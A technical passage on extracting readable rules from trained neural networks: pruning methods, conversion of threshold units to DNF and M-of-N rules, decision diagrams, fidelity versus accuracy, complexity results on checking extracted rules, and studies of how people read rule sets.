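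The twelve-input unit from the discussion of pruning shows how small weights can matter. It had two weights of 3, ten weights of 0.2 and a threshold of 4. When only one of the large-weight inputs is on, it contributes 3, which is 1 below the threshold. The small weights add up to 2, so together they can make up the difference. Dropping even one small connection would move the unit's sum across the threshold on 252 of the 4,096 possible inputs, or about 6%.

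A connection with a larger weight can also be unnecessary. If a unit has two binary inputs with weights of 10 and 3 and a threshold of 5, its possible sums are 0, 3, 10 and 13. Only the first input determines whether the sum exceeds the threshold, so the connection with a weight of 3 can be removed, even though a weight fifteen times smaller had to be kept in the twelve-input unit.

NeuroRule's deletion test also depends on the hidden unit's outgoing weight. If the limit on the product of the incoming and outgoing weights is 0.4 and the outgoing weight is 10, the test would keep all three small connections of the six-weight unit, because their products (1, 0.5 and 0.8) exceed the limit. The side-of-threshold test allows all three to be removed together, regardless of the outgoing weight.

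### What retraining adds

Retraining can shorten conditions where dropping connections alone can't. Suppose two inputs always have the same value and a hidden unit's weight is split between them. After one connection is deleted, retraining can add its weight to the other. FERNN doesn't adjust the remaining weight, so it may have to keep both connections.

The penalty in step 1 makes such sharing less likely. It also keeps the total of the unnecessary weights small. Eighty leftover weights of 0.1 can shift a weighted sum by as much as 8 if they all have the same sign, compared with at most 0.4 for eighty weights of 0.005. Because FERNN does not retrain the network, it depends heavily on the first round of training to separate the useful connections from the rest.

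This is probably why El Mekkaoui and colleagues class FERNN as intrinsic even though it doesn't retrain. They class another method, CRED, as post-hoc, meaning it can work on a network after ordinary training. CRED fits decision trees to both the hidden and the output units, so its conditions on the inputs come from examples, while FERNN takes them from the weights. Fitting trees avoids the need for many weights close to zero, but an ordinary tree can only approximate a hidden unit's slanted boundary in steps.

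### Results, and which network the rules describe

Setiono and Leow claim in their abstract that FERNN's trees were comparable in size and accuracy to those from another method that prunes and retrains the network. The abstract doesn't name the other method or give any figures. *A connectionist approach to generating oblique decision trees* had already described a similar method, which also grew trees on hidden activations, but only after pruning the network.

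If the claim holds generally, it is a good argument for FERNN, which would get the same result with less computation. It doesn't show that FERNN's rules are better. It also leaves open how easy the rules are to read, because the size of a tree doesn't reflect the length of its conditions. Retraining lets the remaining weights compensate for deleted ones, so the pruned network's rules could well have shorter conditions.

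Pruning continued in this line of work after FERNN. For example, Kalaiarasi, Sainarayanan and colleagues (2008) combined pruned networks with decision trees in *Investigation of Data Mining Using Pruned Artificial Neural Network Tree*.

FERNN's inequalities use the network's original weights rather than those of a pruned and retrained replacement. For someone who needs to understand a particular network, this matters more than FERNN's speed. An auditor could in principle apply steps 2 to 4 to a lending network already in use, given the full access that *Demystifying Deep Neural Networks Through Interpretation* (2020) lists as a requirement. However, the conditions might be very long if the network was trained without a penalty.

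Suppose the auditor wants to know whether the network uses zip codes. The weights on the zip-code inputs show how far those inputs can shift each hidden unit's weighted sum. If the shift is too small to carry any applicant across a threshold in the tree, zip codes can't change the tree's decision. They could still change the network's decision, because the output layer uses the exact activations. Small shifts in several hidden units might reverse the outcome for an applicant close to the network's decision boundary.

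## Rewriting a linear inequality as a disjunctive normal form

NeuroLinear and FERNN both describe a hidden unit by a linear inequality on its inputs. If the inputs are binary, the inequality is a Boolean function, so it has an exact disjunctive normal form (DNF). One way to get the DNF is to write an AND for each input pattern that satisfies the inequality and join the ANDs with OR, but linear inequalities allow a shorter form and a quicker way to find it.

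### The conversion

In the discussion of FERNN, a unit with six weights kept three of them after the small ones were dropped. With its inputs renamed a, b and c, the remaining condition is

4a − 3b + 2.5c ≥ 1.2.

The conversion takes four steps:

1. Replace each input that has a negative weight with its negation. Since b = 1 − (not b), the term −3b equals 3(not b) − 3. Moving the constant to the other side gives 4a + 3(not b) + 2.5c ≥ 4.2.
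2. Sort the weights from largest to smallest.
3. List the minimal sets of conditions, meaning those whose weights add up to the threshold or more but would fall short if any member were removed.
4. Write each set as an AND, and join the ANDs with OR.

No single weight reaches 4.2, but the sum of any two does (7, 6.5 and 5.5). The DNF is therefore "(a and not b) or (a and c) or (not b and c)", which is the same as the M-of-N rule "2 of {a, not b, c}".

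The weights are unequal, yet the rule treats the three conditions as interchangeable. That depends on the threshold. With the same weights, other thresholds produce other rules:

| Threshold after step 1 | Shortest DNF |
|---|---|
| Above 0, up to 2.5 | a or (not b) or c |
| Above 2.5, up to 3 | a or (not b) |
| Above 3, up to 4 | a or (not b and c) |
| Above 4, up to 5.5 | (a and not b) or (a and c) or (not b and c) |
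| Above 5.5, up to 6.5 | (a and not b) or (a and c) |
| Above 6.5, up to 7 | a and not b |
| Above 7, up to 9.5 | a and not b and c |

Sorting the weights makes step 3 efficient. The search goes through the conditions from the largest weight to the smallest and tries both including and skipping each one. When the running total reaches the threshold, the search records the set and stops following that branch. It also abandons a branch if adding all the remaining weights would still leave the total below the threshold.

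Every set recorded in this way is minimal. The total was too low before the search added the last condition, and that condition has the smallest weight in the set, so removing any other would lower the total by at least as much. Every branch that the search doesn't abandon leads to at least one minimal set, so for a single unit the conversion is slow only when the DNF itself is long.

### Why there is only one shortest form

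After step 1 all the weights are positive, so making another condition true cannot make the inequality false. The shortest DNF is therefore unique.

Suppose a and "not b" hold for an input but c doesn't. The inequality is true for this input, so any exact DNF must contain an AND that is true for it. That AND can't require c. It can't leave out "not b" either, because it would then be true when only a holds, and the inequality is false in that case. It can't leave out a for the same reason. So it must contain both a and "not b". It might also contain "not c", but deleting "not c" shortens the AND and keeps the DNF exact. The same reasoning applies to every minimal set, and each set needs its own AND, so the list from step 3 is the only shortest DNF.

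Two people who convert the same inequality correctly will therefore arrive at the same rule, but they can't recover the weights from that rule. The inequality a + (not b) + c ≥ 2 has the same DNF as the example, and the DNF doesn't show how close any input came to the threshold.

A middle interval, which combines two inequalities, can have more than one shortest disjunctive normal form. The condition 1 ≤ x₁ + x₂ + x₃ < 3 holds when the three inputs are not all equal. One of its shortest forms is "(x₁ and not x₂) or (x₂ and not x₃) or (x₃ and not x₁)". Another is "(x₂ and not x₁) or (x₃ and not x₂) or (x₁ and not x₃)". The two forms share no AND term but are true for exactly the same inputs.

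It can also fail when some input patterns are impossible. Suppose three binary inputs encode a colour as red, green or blue, so exactly one of them is 1. Then "not red" means the same as "green or blue", and the rules could use either.

### KT and SUBSET

The early extraction algorithms are versions of this search. Fu (1991), in *Rule Learning by Searching on Adapted Nets*, introduced the KT algorithm, which learns confirming rules, which support a conclusion, and disconfirming rules, which count against it. It works on networks with one or more layers. The example unit's confirming rule is "2 of {a, not b, c}". Reversing the inequality and repeating step 1 gives 4(not a) + 3b + 2.5(not c) > 5.3. Any two of these weights again sum to more than the threshold, so the disconfirming rule is "2 of {not a, b, not c}". Fu tested KT on detecting wind shear with infrared sensors and reported success.

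In *Interpretation of Artificial Neural Networks*, Towell and Shavlik describe SUBSET, a simple method that searches exhaustively for sets of connections whose weights guarantee that a unit is active. El Mekkaoui and colleagues outline a breadth-first version that tests single connections first, then pairs, then larger sets, and removes redundant rules at the end.

Such a search soon becomes impractical. Suppose a unit has 21 inputs with equal weights and is active when at least 11 of them are 1. Every set of 11 inputs is minimal, so the shortest DNF has 352,716 ANDs with 11 conditions each. A breadth-first search would have to test 1,048,575 smaller sets before it found the first minimal set. The M-of-N form needs only one rule, "11 of 21".

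Majority rules like this one need the most ANDs. By Sperner's theorem, a collection of sets in which none contains another is largest when every set has about half the elements, so no inequality over 21 binary inputs needs more than 352,716 ANDs. The maximum is 10 for five inputs and 462 for eleven, but exceeds 300 million for 31.

Unequal weights often lead to a shorter DNF. For instance, 8a + 4b + 2c + d ≥ 5 is equivalent to "a or (b and c) or (b and d)". This isn't an M-of-N rule, because a alone is enough while b also requires c or d. Whether a DNF or an M-of-N rule is the better form depends on the unit.

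El Mekkaoui and colleagues list several ways to speed up the search. One is to limit the number of conditions in a rule. In the 21-input example, a limit of five conditions leaves only 27,895 sets to test, but none of them activates the unit, so the search finds no rule. Another is to consider only combinations that occur in the data, which keeps the list short but may leave out rules needed for new inputs.

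A limited search can still be sound, meaning that every rule it finds holds for the unit, even if it misses others. In *Symbolic knowledge extraction from trained neural networks*, Garcez, Broda and Gabbay (2001) proved soundness for a method that also captures nonmonotonic rules, whose conclusions may no longer follow once more facts are known. Negative weights produce such rules. In the example, a alone activates the unit, but a and b together don't.

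All these searches assume a unit's inputs are 0 or 1. This is true of binary attributes but only approximately true of hidden activations. Suppose an output unit has five incoming weights of 1 and a threshold of 4.8. The search would give the rule "active if all five hidden units are active". But if each active hidden unit outputs only 0.9, the weighted sum is 4.5 and the output unit stays inactive.

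One remedy is to make the activation function steeper. *Eclectic Extraction of Propositional Rules from Neural Networks* (Al Iqbal, 2011) recommends multiplying the sigmoid's input by more than 100. With a factor of 100, a weighted sum of just 0.05 gives an activation of 0.993. The network has to be trained with the steeper function, so this doesn't help with a network already in use.

### Finding M-of-N rules by averaging weights

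Even with shortcuts, Towell and Shavlik found that SUBSET tended to produce repetitive rules with conditions that were hard to interpret. They noticed that its rule sets often contained M-of-N concepts written out at length, so they designed an algorithm to look for those directly. It has six steps:

1. For each hidden and output unit, group connections with similar weights.
2. Replace each weight with its group's average.
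3. Remove any group that doesn't affect whether the unit is active.
4. Keep the weights fixed and retrain the biases.
5. Write one rule per unit, with the bias as a threshold and the remaining connections as weighted conditions.
6. Where possible, simplify the rule so that it no longer needs weights.

Their example is a unit Z with seven inputs and a threshold of 10.9. Three of the weights, on A, C and F, average 6.1, and the other four average 1.1. One large weight and all four small ones add up to 10.5, which is below the threshold, while two large weights alone add up to 12.2, which is above it. The small weights therefore never affect whether Z is active, and the rule is "if 2 of {A, C, F}, then Z".

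Averaging can also change what a unit does. With weights of 4, 3 and 2.5 on a, "not b" and c, and a threshold of 3.5, the table above gives "a or (not b and c)". Replacing all three weights with their average, 3.17, would change the rule to "2 of {a, not b, c}", which is false when only a holds. Towell and Shavlik reduce this risk by merging groups of weights only if they are within 0.25 of each other, so these three weights would stay separate.

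Removing groups is less reliable than the example suggests. The algorithm usually removes a group if doing so causes no training example to be misclassified, but a new example might be misclassified without it. Retraining the biases then changes the network again, although the grouped weights stay the same.

Towell and Shavlik tested the method on two problems in molecular biology, recognising promoters (the stretches of DNA where a cell starts to copy a gene) and finding splice junctions. Their KBANN algorithm builds the initial network from existing rules written by specialists, and training then refines it. The specialists' rules classified only 50% of the promoter examples and 61% of the splice-junction examples correctly.

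They repeated ten-fold cross-validation eleven times and measured accuracy on the test examples. The M-of-N rules were more accurate than SUBSET's on both problems, with 99.5% confidence, though repeated cross-validation tends to overstate confidence. SUBSET's rules were significantly less accurate than the networks. The M-of-N rules were at least as accurate as the networks, but the differences were not statistically significant.

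In earlier tests, the M-of-N rules had been more accurate than the networks on both problems. Towell and Shavlik suspect that averaging and removing weights reduces overfitting, the tendency to learn accidental details of the training examples. Their evidence is that the gap between training and test accuracy was smaller for the rules, and that changing the training to reduce overfitting improved the networks but left the rules about the same. If they are right, the rules became more accurate by matching the networks less closely.

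The promoter network had about 3,000 connections, and the rules extracted from it fit into one table. Under one rule, a region matches if at least two of three listed bases are in place and none of three other conditions holds. Other rules kept their weights, including one that requires a total above 10, where each match with a five-base pattern adds 4 and other matches add or subtract smaller amounts. Three matches with the pattern contribute 12, which is enough unless the other terms lower the total by 2 or more. Towell and Shavlik call the table "somewhat murky" but vastly easier to understand than the network.

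The extracted rules accept partial matches with certain DNA sequences, which suggests that the exact matches the specialists required may not be biologically necessary. Training also led the network to disregard a large part of the specialists' rules. EITHER, a program that revises rules without a network, dropped the same ones, so the extraction method is less likely to have caused the omissions.

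### Training a network whose units are already M-of-N rules

Grouping similar weights after training is unnecessary if they all have the same size already. *Extracting M-of-N rules from trained neural networks* (Setiono, 2000) uses inputs that are either −1 or 1 and applies the hyperbolic tangent to each weighted input to a hidden unit. For such inputs, tanh(wx) equals x × tanh(w), so even a moderately large weight acts almost like a weight of 1 or −1. For example, tanh(3) = 0.995.

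With weights of exactly 1 or −1, each input adds 1 to the weighted sum if its sign agrees with the weight's and subtracts 1 if it doesn't. If k of n inputs agree, the sum is k − (n − k) = 2k − n. The sum reaches a threshold t when k is at least (n + t)/2. For example, if a unit has five inputs and a threshold of 0.4, k must be at least 2.7, so the rule is "3 of 5".

Setiono reports simple and accurate rules on several widely used data sets, including some with thousands of examples and many attributes. However, equal weights limit the conditions that each hidden unit can represent. For example, a unit with equal weights can't represent "a or (not b and c)", because a would need more weight than the other two conditions. The network needs several hidden units to represent such a condition, and the extraction method has to combine their rules.

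### Decision diagrams

A decision diagram is a compact alternative to a DNF for units with unequal weights. It tests the inputs in a fixed order, like a decision tree, but different branches can lead to the same node whenever the remaining inputs would affect the result in the same way.

For "2 of {a, not b, c}", the diagram tests a, then b. If a and "not b" both hold, the answer is yes, and if neither holds, it is no. If exactly one holds, the answer depends on c, so both of these branches lead to the same test of c. The diagram has four nodes: one for a, two for b and one for c.

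The savings grow quickly with the number of inputs. In the "11 of 21" example, each node represents the number of ones and zeros read so far. The answer is known once there are eleven of either, so each count runs from 0 to 10, and the diagram has 11 × 11 = 121 nodes. It still contains 352,716 paths to "yes", one for each AND in the DNF.

The twelve-input unit from the section on pruning is another example. It has two weights of 3 and ten of 0.2, and it is active when its weighted sum exceeds 4. Its DNF has 421 ANDs, but its decision diagram has 33 nodes. Three nodes test the two large-weight inputs, and the other 30 together check whether at least six of the ten small-weight inputs are 1.

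Adnan Darwiche and his co-authors have compiled the threshold units of trained networks into diagrams of this kind. The method works well if the weights are whole numbers or have few decimal places, because many branches reach the same partial sum. For instance, if positive weights with two decimal places add up to 10, there are at most 1,001 partial sums, so a unit with 20 inputs needs at most about 20,000 nodes. Weights with many decimal places may produce few matching sums and a very large diagram. Rounding them helps but may change the unit's output for some inputs.

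A diagram with hundreds of nodes is no easier for a person to read than the weights, but a computer can use it to answer questions about the unit exactly. It can count the input combinations that activate the unit without listing them, by working backwards from the last input. For the twelve-input unit, the count is 1,796 out of 4,096. The computer can also check whether an input ever affects the output, or whether two units always give the same output.

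*Extracting Boolean and Probabilistic Rules from Trained Neural Networks* (Liu, Melkman and Akutsu, 2020) presents an algorithm that extracts Boolean functions from networks of threshold units.

### Joining the rules of many units

A network can be hard to describe even if each of its units has a very short rule. Suppose a logical formula is an AND of many clauses, each an OR of three conditions, such as "p or q or not r". A network that computes this formula is easy to build. Each hidden unit represents one clause and follows a "1 of 3" rule, and the output unit is active when all the hidden units are.

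The output can be active if and only if some input satisfies every clause at once. Deciding whether such an input exists is the satisfiability problem, which no known algorithm solves quickly in every case. An algorithm that always found a network's shortest DNF quickly would also solve satisfiability quickly, because the shortest DNF has no ANDs exactly when the output is never active. Golea (1996) studied the difficulty of extraction itself in *On the complexity of rule extraction from neural networks and network-querying*.

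Restricting the weights doesn't remove this difficulty. *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks* considers networks of threshold units in which every weight and bias is −1, 0 or 1, so that each unit follows an M-of-N rule. Even for these networks, deciding whether a given rule always holds is co-NP-complete. A single counterexample refutes a false rule, but no known method quickly confirms every true one. Setiono's equal weights therefore make only the first half of the extraction easy.

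These results concern the worst case, which small networks can avoid. NeuroRule's pruned network had seven binary inputs, so a program could check all 128 input patterns almost instantly. With 60 inputs there would be more than 10¹⁸ patterns, so extraction would depend on the network having structure that a program could exploit.

In practice, methods produce a short DNF that isn't necessarily the shortest. Al Iqbal's HERETIC fits a decision tree to each unit, turns the trees into DNF and substitutes them into one another until only the original inputs remain. He expects the result to be as incomprehensible as the network, so he simplifies it with Espresso, a program that engineers use to minimise logic circuits. Espresso uses heuristics and doesn't guarantee the shortest form.

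This simplification can take far longer than Al Iqbal's estimate, which is proportional to the square of the number of inputs. A DNF over 21 inputs may have 352,716 ANDs, and just reading them takes far more than 21² steps. HERETIC's trees keep the DNF of a single unit shorter than that, because a tree has no more leaves than there are training examples, but substitution can still multiply the number of ANDs at every layer.

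### Continuous inputs

The conversion to DNF requires binary inputs. If two or more continuous inputs have nonzero weights, the inequality's boundary is slanted, and in general no finite DNF with conditions such as "x₁ ≥ 0.4" can match it exactly.

The cut-offs in a finite DNF divide the input space into a finite number of boxes. Each condition is either true throughout a box or false throughout it, so the DNF has a single truth value in each box. But a slanted boundary that crosses the space must pass through the inside of at least one box. The inequality is true on one side of the boundary and false on the other, so the DNF must be wrong on one side within that box. Smaller boxes reduce this error but cannot eliminate it.

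El Mekkaoui and colleagues note that most extraction methods were designed for discrete inputs and typically need continuous ones to be divided into bins first. An example shows what this costs. Suppose n inputs are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1, and a unit is active when their sum is at least n/2. Divide each input into ten equal bins numbered 0 to 9, and let the rules depend only on the sum of the bin numbers. The best cut-off for that sum gives the following results:

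| Continuous inputs | ANDs in the shortest DNF | Inputs on which the DNF is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 5.0% |
| 3 | 75 | 2.5% |
| 4 | 670 | 3.9% |
| 5 | 6,000 | 2.8% |

The error stays small, but each extra input makes the DNF roughly eight or nine times as long. Using fewer bins would shorten the DNF but increase the error. For five inputs, the original inequality is exact and needs only five coefficients and a threshold.

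A unit with only one continuous input and a few binary inputs can be written as an exact DNF without binning, because each combination of the binary inputs gives an exact cut-off for the continuous one. For example, if x is continuous and a is binary, 0.5x + 2a ≥ 3 is equivalent to "x ≥ 6, or a = 1 and x ≥ 2".

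## Testing whether the rules match the network

An inequality or a disjunctive normal form can describe a single hidden unit exactly. The finished rules can still disagree with the network, because they use only the interval each activation falls into, while the network uses its exact value.

Suppose a network has two hidden units and outputs class 1 when H₁ + H₂ is positive and class 0 otherwise. An extraction method splits each unit's activations into two intervals at 0. Point A has activations (−0.2, 0.6), which sum to 0.4, so the network assigns it to class 1. Point B has activations (−0.6, 0.2), which sum to −0.4, so the network assigns it to class 0. H₁ is negative and H₂ is positive for both points, so any rule that uses only these intervals must give them the same class.

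If the training data contain A but not B, the method will produce the rule "if H₁ is negative and H₂ is positive, then class 1", which classifies A correctly but misclassifies B. NeuroRule's accuracy check and Chi2's no-conflict condition wouldn't detect the error, because both use only the training examples.

If the training data also included B, Chi2 would have to keep another boundary, such as H₁ = −0.4. That would separate A from B, but a new point at (−0.3, 0.1) would fall in A's cell even though the network assigns it to class 0. More examples can shrink the mixed cells but can't remove them all, because the network's boundary is diagonal.

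### Training examples, test examples and all possible inputs

Agreement on the training examples is weak evidence that the rules match the network, because the method chose its intervals to fit those examples. Agreement on separate test examples estimates how often the rules will match the network on new inputs from the same source. Testing can show that the rules and the network compute the same function only if it covers every possible input.

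Published evaluations usually measure how often the rules and the network agree on a sample. Zhou writes that fidelity is normally the percentage of test examples on which they agree. Adrian Wurm, in *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks*, says that terms like this often refer to agreement with the training data. Some papers don't report fidelity, and NeuroLinear's published accuracies only narrow the range it could fall in.

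Rules can match the network on every case in a small test set and still disagree with it on many others. If the true rate of disagreement were 9.5%, the rules would still match the network on all 30 patients in a test set 5% of the time, so a perfect match on 30 patients doesn't rule out a rate that high. With 300 patients and no disagreements, the corresponding rate is 1%.

Measuring fidelity, unlike accuracy, doesn't require knowing the correct classes, so an evaluator can compare the network and the rules on as many artificial inputs as time allows. But the result depends on how the evaluator generates those inputs. Random inputs for the heart-disease network would include patients with two types of chest pain at once, and disagreements about such patients don't matter in practice.

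A fidelity figure also needs a baseline. If a network and an ordinary decision tree are each 95% accurate on a two-class problem, the tree has a fidelity of at least 90% even though nobody used the network to build it. If a network assigns 90% of inputs to class 0, the rule "always class 0" has a fidelity of 90% but doesn't explain how the network chooses a class.

### Explaining a network or learning better rules

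Zhou came to the conflict between fidelity and accuracy through his own work. He and two colleagues had published an extraction algorithm with two configurations. One produced rules with high fidelity and moderate accuracy, and the other did the reverse. The usual criteria, from Andrews, Diederich and Tickle, were fidelity, accuracy, consistency and comprehensibility, and they gave no reason to prefer either configuration. (Consistency here means that rules from separate training sessions give the test examples the same classes.)

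Rules with 100% fidelity make the same errors as their network, so they can't be more accurate than the network.

Zhou concludes that the field had confused two goals: producing a readable classifier, which he calls rule extraction "using" neural networks, and understanding the network itself, which he calls rule extraction "for" neural networks. He drops fidelity from the criteria for the first goal and accuracy from those for the second, but keeps consistency and comprehensibility for both. He considers a readable classifier the main goal, since people choose a network because it's more accurate than the alternatives on their problem.

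Fidelity and accuracy conflict only on examples the network gets wrong. Suppose that on 100 test examples with two classes, the network is right on 85, the rules are right on 88, and the two agree on 91. Of the nine disagreements, the rules must be right on six and the network on three. Correcting the rules on those three would raise their fidelity to 94% and their accuracy to 91%. On the other six, changing the rules to match the network would raise fidelity but lower accuracy.

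Fidelity can also help someone who cares only about accuracy. If labelled examples are scarce and the network is accurate, its predictions for unlabelled inputs provide extra examples for learning rules. The final test should still be the rules' accuracy.

Setiono and Liu compare NeuroLinear with C4.5rules, which suits the goal of learning better rules. Löfström and Johansson ask the question behind such tests, which is whether the extracted model is more or less accurate than a transparent model, such as a decision tree, learned directly from the data. If the extracted model is no more accurate and no easier to read, there was little point in training the network.

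The same comparison is almost no help in judging whether the rules explain the network, because C4.5rules doesn't use the network. A better test of this would be to train a decision tree on the network's predictions and compare its fidelity with that of the extracted rules. If the tree matched the network as closely with equally readable rules, examining the network's weights and activations would have brought no benefit by this measure.

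### Checking a rule against every input

Wurm studied how hard it is to check whether a rule holds for all inputs. A rule states that whenever the input meets one condition, the output meets another. His main results concern networks of ReLU units, which output their weighted sum when it is positive and 0 otherwise.

Wurm proves that deciding whether propositional, oblique or M-of-N rules hold for a ReLU network is co-NP-complete, as it is for the threshold networks in the previous section. A method that quickly confirmed every true rule could also be used to solve thousands of other problems that computer scientists believe have no fast solution.

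Wurm defines the three kinds of rule so that every propositional rule is also an oblique rule and every oblique rule is also an M-of-N rule. Checking oblique or M-of-N rules is therefore at least as hard as checking propositional rules, so a proof that checking propositional rules is hard covers all three kinds.

The proof starts from 3SAT, the satisfiability problem for clauses of three conditions described in the previous section, and translates it into a question about a rule. The translation uses a function f that leaves numbers between 0 and 1 unchanged, raises negative numbers to 0 and lowers numbers above 1 to 1. A few ReLU units can compute f. The network then has these parts:

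1. For each variable, the network has an input x between 0 and 1.
2. From each input it computes f(2x − 1), which stands for "true", and f(1 − 2x), which stands for "false". At most one of them is above 0.
3. For each clause, it adds the three matching values and applies f to the sum.
4. It adds the values of all q clauses, subtracts q − 1, and replaces a negative result with 0.

The rule to check is "if every input is between 0 and 1, then the output is below 1". If some choice of true and false values satisfies all q clauses, setting the inputs to 1 for true and 0 for false gives every clause the value 1. The output is then q − (q − 1) = 1, so the rule fails. If no choice satisfies all the clauses, at least one clause has the value 0 at any input. The other clauses add up to at most q − 1, so the output is 0 and the rule holds.

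For example, let the clauses be "p or q or r" and "not p or not q or r". With inputs 0.9, 0.2 and 0.5 for p, q and r, the clause values are 0.8 and 0.6, so the output is 0.8 + 0.6 − 1 = 0.4. With inputs 1, 0 and 0, both clause values and the output are 1. The rule is therefore false, and the assignment p = true, q = false, r = false satisfies the clauses.

Allowing some tolerance doesn't make these rules easier to check. The output is either 0 everywhere in the permitted range or 1 somewhere in it, so the rule "the output is below 0.5" is just as hard to check.

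The same network shows why random testing can't replace a proof. Suppose there are 60 variables and exactly one choice of values satisfies all the clauses. Apart from boundary points, the output is above 0 only when every input is on the correct side of 0.5, a region that makes up 1/2⁶⁰ of the input space. The rule is false, but a billion random inputs would have less than a one-in-a-billion chance of revealing a mistake.

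Wurm's construction has four hidden layers, but checking can be hard with only one. The clause network in the discussion of disjunctive normal forms had a single hidden layer of threshold units and led to the same problem. Finding rules is generally no easier than checking them. Zhou cites Golea's result that extracting rules from a trained network and learning them directly from data are both NP-hard in many cases.

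### Consistent and exhaustive rule sets

Wurm also considers sets of rules without a given network. He calls a set consistent if at least one network satisfies all its rules. This meaning of "consistent" is unrelated to the agreement between training sessions mentioned above. A set is exhaustive if, for every input, the rules permit at most one output.

If the extracted rules contradict each other, the extraction went wrong, because rules that all hold for the original network must be consistent. Consistency doesn't prove that the extraction worked, though, since a consistent set of rules may describe some other network.

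Wurm shows that deciding consistency and deciding exhaustiveness are both co-NP-hard for ReLU networks with propositional, oblique and M-of-N rules. Both problems are therefore at least as hard as checking rules, and may be harder. The proof for consistency again starts from 3SAT. One rule requires the output to be 0 everywhere, and other rules require it to be 1 at any input of zeros and ones that satisfies the clauses. A network can obey all of them only if no such input exists.

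The difficulty doesn't arise for rules that only state a direction, such as "if x₁ increases, the output doesn't decrease". A network whose output never changes satisfies every rule of this kind, so a set of these rules is always consistent and never exhaustive.

FERNN's decision tree gives every input exactly one class, so it avoids both questions as far as classes are concerned. El Mekkaoui and colleagues list completeness, the share of examples that the rules cover, as a separate measure. It is always 100% for a rule list with a default class, because the default covers any input the other rules miss. Neither the tree nor a default class ensures that the rules give the same class as the network.

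Wurm proves a stronger limit for numerical outputs. If a finite set of propositional, oblique and M-of-N rules is both consistent and exhaustive for ReLU networks, the network it describes must have a constant output. This is because a network whose output varies must have a small region where the output slopes and each rule's condition either holds or fails throughout. One can then build a second network that obeys the same rules but computes a different function, by giving each point in this region the output that the original gave at a nearby point in the region.

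The two rules extracted from the three-input example network still determine the class of every input, but they don't give the network's output, which is 0.890 for one member of class 1 and 0.954 for the other two.

### Checking small networks

Despite a worst-case result, it may still be possible to check a particular network, such as NeuroRule's pruned network with its 128 input patterns. With continuous inputs, a program can list the possible on/off patterns of the ReLU units. The network is linear within each pattern, so linear programming (a standard method for solving systems of linear inequalities) can quickly find an input that breaks the rule or show that the pattern contains none.

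Ten ReLU units have at most 1,024 activation patterns, and many of these may be impossible. For example, a single hidden layer with 20 units could have more than a million patterns, but with two continuous inputs at most 211 can occur, apart from borderline cases, because 20 lines divide a plane into at most 211 regions.

In 1995, Thrun published Validity Interval Analysis (VIA), a method for checking rules against a network. As El Mekkaoui and colleagues describe it, VIA turns a rule's conditions into ranges of activations, passes these ranges through the network, and uses linear programming to determine whether they are compatible with the rule's conclusion. VIA is much older than Wurm's work, although Wurm writes that, to his knowledge, nobody had tried to verify extracted rules before.

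A simplified check that uses only ranges works on the three-input example network, where H₁ = tanh(2x₁ + 2x₂ + 2x₃ − 3), H₂ = tanh(2x₁ − 2x₃ − 1), and the class is 1 when 4H₁ − 4H₂ − 4 is positive. The check can test the rule "if x₁ = 1 and x₃ = 1, then class 1" with x₂ ranging from 0 to 1. H₁ then lies between 0.762 and 0.995, and H₂ is −0.762. The output's weighted sum is at least 4 × 0.762 + 4 × 0.762 − 4 ≈ 2.1, which is positive, so the rule holds for every such x₂.

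The rule "if x₃ = 0, then class 0" is harder to confirm. With x₁ and x₂ anywhere from 0 to 1, H₁ is at most 0.762 and H₂ is at least −0.762, so these ranges allow a weighted sum as high as 2.1. No input reaches that value, because H₁ is highest when x₁ = 1 and H₂ is lowest when x₁ = 0. If the range of x₁ is split at 0.5, H₁ is at most 0 in the lower half and H₂ is at least 0 in the upper half. The weighted sum is then at most 3.05 − 4 = −0.95 in either half, which proves the rule.

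Splitting is practical with three inputs. With many inputs it may produce a huge number of boxes, in line with Wurm's result.

### Whether people can use the rules

Papers on rule extraction usually measure comprehensibility by counting the rules and the conditions in each rule. These counts are easy to compute, but they measure only indirectly what a reader can do with the rules.

Even when fidelity is high, readers can mispredict the network's answers by applying the rules incorrectly. Suppose a set of rules for two classes has a fidelity of 95%, and a person applies it correctly 90% of the time. If the person's errors are independent of the rules' errors, the person will predict the network's answer correctly 86% of the time. With a simpler set that has a fidelity of 92% but is applied correctly 98% of the time, the person would be right 90% of the time.

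Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, tested which features of a rule set slow people down. They wrote the rule sets by hand, with each condition in disjunctive normal form. They recruited 150 people online for each of six experiments and excluded those who failed the practice questions, which left between 52 and 70 per experiment.

The rules described either the food preferences of imaginary aliens or the medicines that suited them, so nobody could rely on prior knowledge. Participants had to predict a recommendation from the rules, check a given recommendation, or decide whether a change in one observation would alter the result. Lage and colleagues estimated how each feature affected the time people took to reach a correct answer:

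| Change to the rule set | Extra seconds, food | Extra seconds, medicine |
|---|---|---|
| One more line | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| One more term in each line's output | 1.6 | 2.4 |
| One more newly defined concept | 5.9 | 6.0 |
| Concepts written out instead of named | −7.9 | −13.0 |
| One more repetition of the input conditions | 0.9 | 1.9 |

New concepts had by far the largest effect per item, and two of them added about as much time as ten lines. Lines and output terms had statistically significant effects in only one of the two domains, and repeated conditions had no significant effect in either.

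People were also faster when the rules spelled out a concept in full each time than when they defined it once and referred to it by name. Decompositional methods produce intermediate rules that define a new concept for each hidden unit, so this finding suggests that substituting the inputs into the final rules helps readers, at least while those rules stay short. The experiment used no more than five concepts, and substitution in a larger network can produce thousands of terms.

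Accuracy didn't depend clearly on any of these features. Lage and colleagues think the effects appeared in response time instead because participants were told to put accuracy before speed. In the same group's earlier study, *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems* (2018), accuracy fell slightly as the rule sets got longer.

People also took 9 to 21 seconds longer to decide whether a changed observation would alter the result than to make a prediction, and they made more mistakes. Auditors often have to answer questions about such changes, such as whether an applicant would have received a loan with a different income.

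The form of the rules may matter as much as their length. *Multi-Value Rule Sets* (2017) reports a survey, sent to 70 undergraduates, in which students made predictions using several types of rule-based model. They were least accurate with a list of rules joined by "else if", where a rule applies only if all the earlier ones fail. They were fastest with the paper's own compact format, taking less than half as long as with two of the older methods. The models also differed in content, so the survey doesn't isolate the effect of the format. But Lage and colleagues cite another study in which people described a model's decision boundaries faster and more accurately from unordered rules than from ordered lists.

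They also cite a study that found that people preferred decision trees without oblique splits. This fits the experiment in the section on NeuroLinear, where decision tables did better than oblique rules. Neither result shows how people would cope with a large set of propositional rules that replaced a single inequality.

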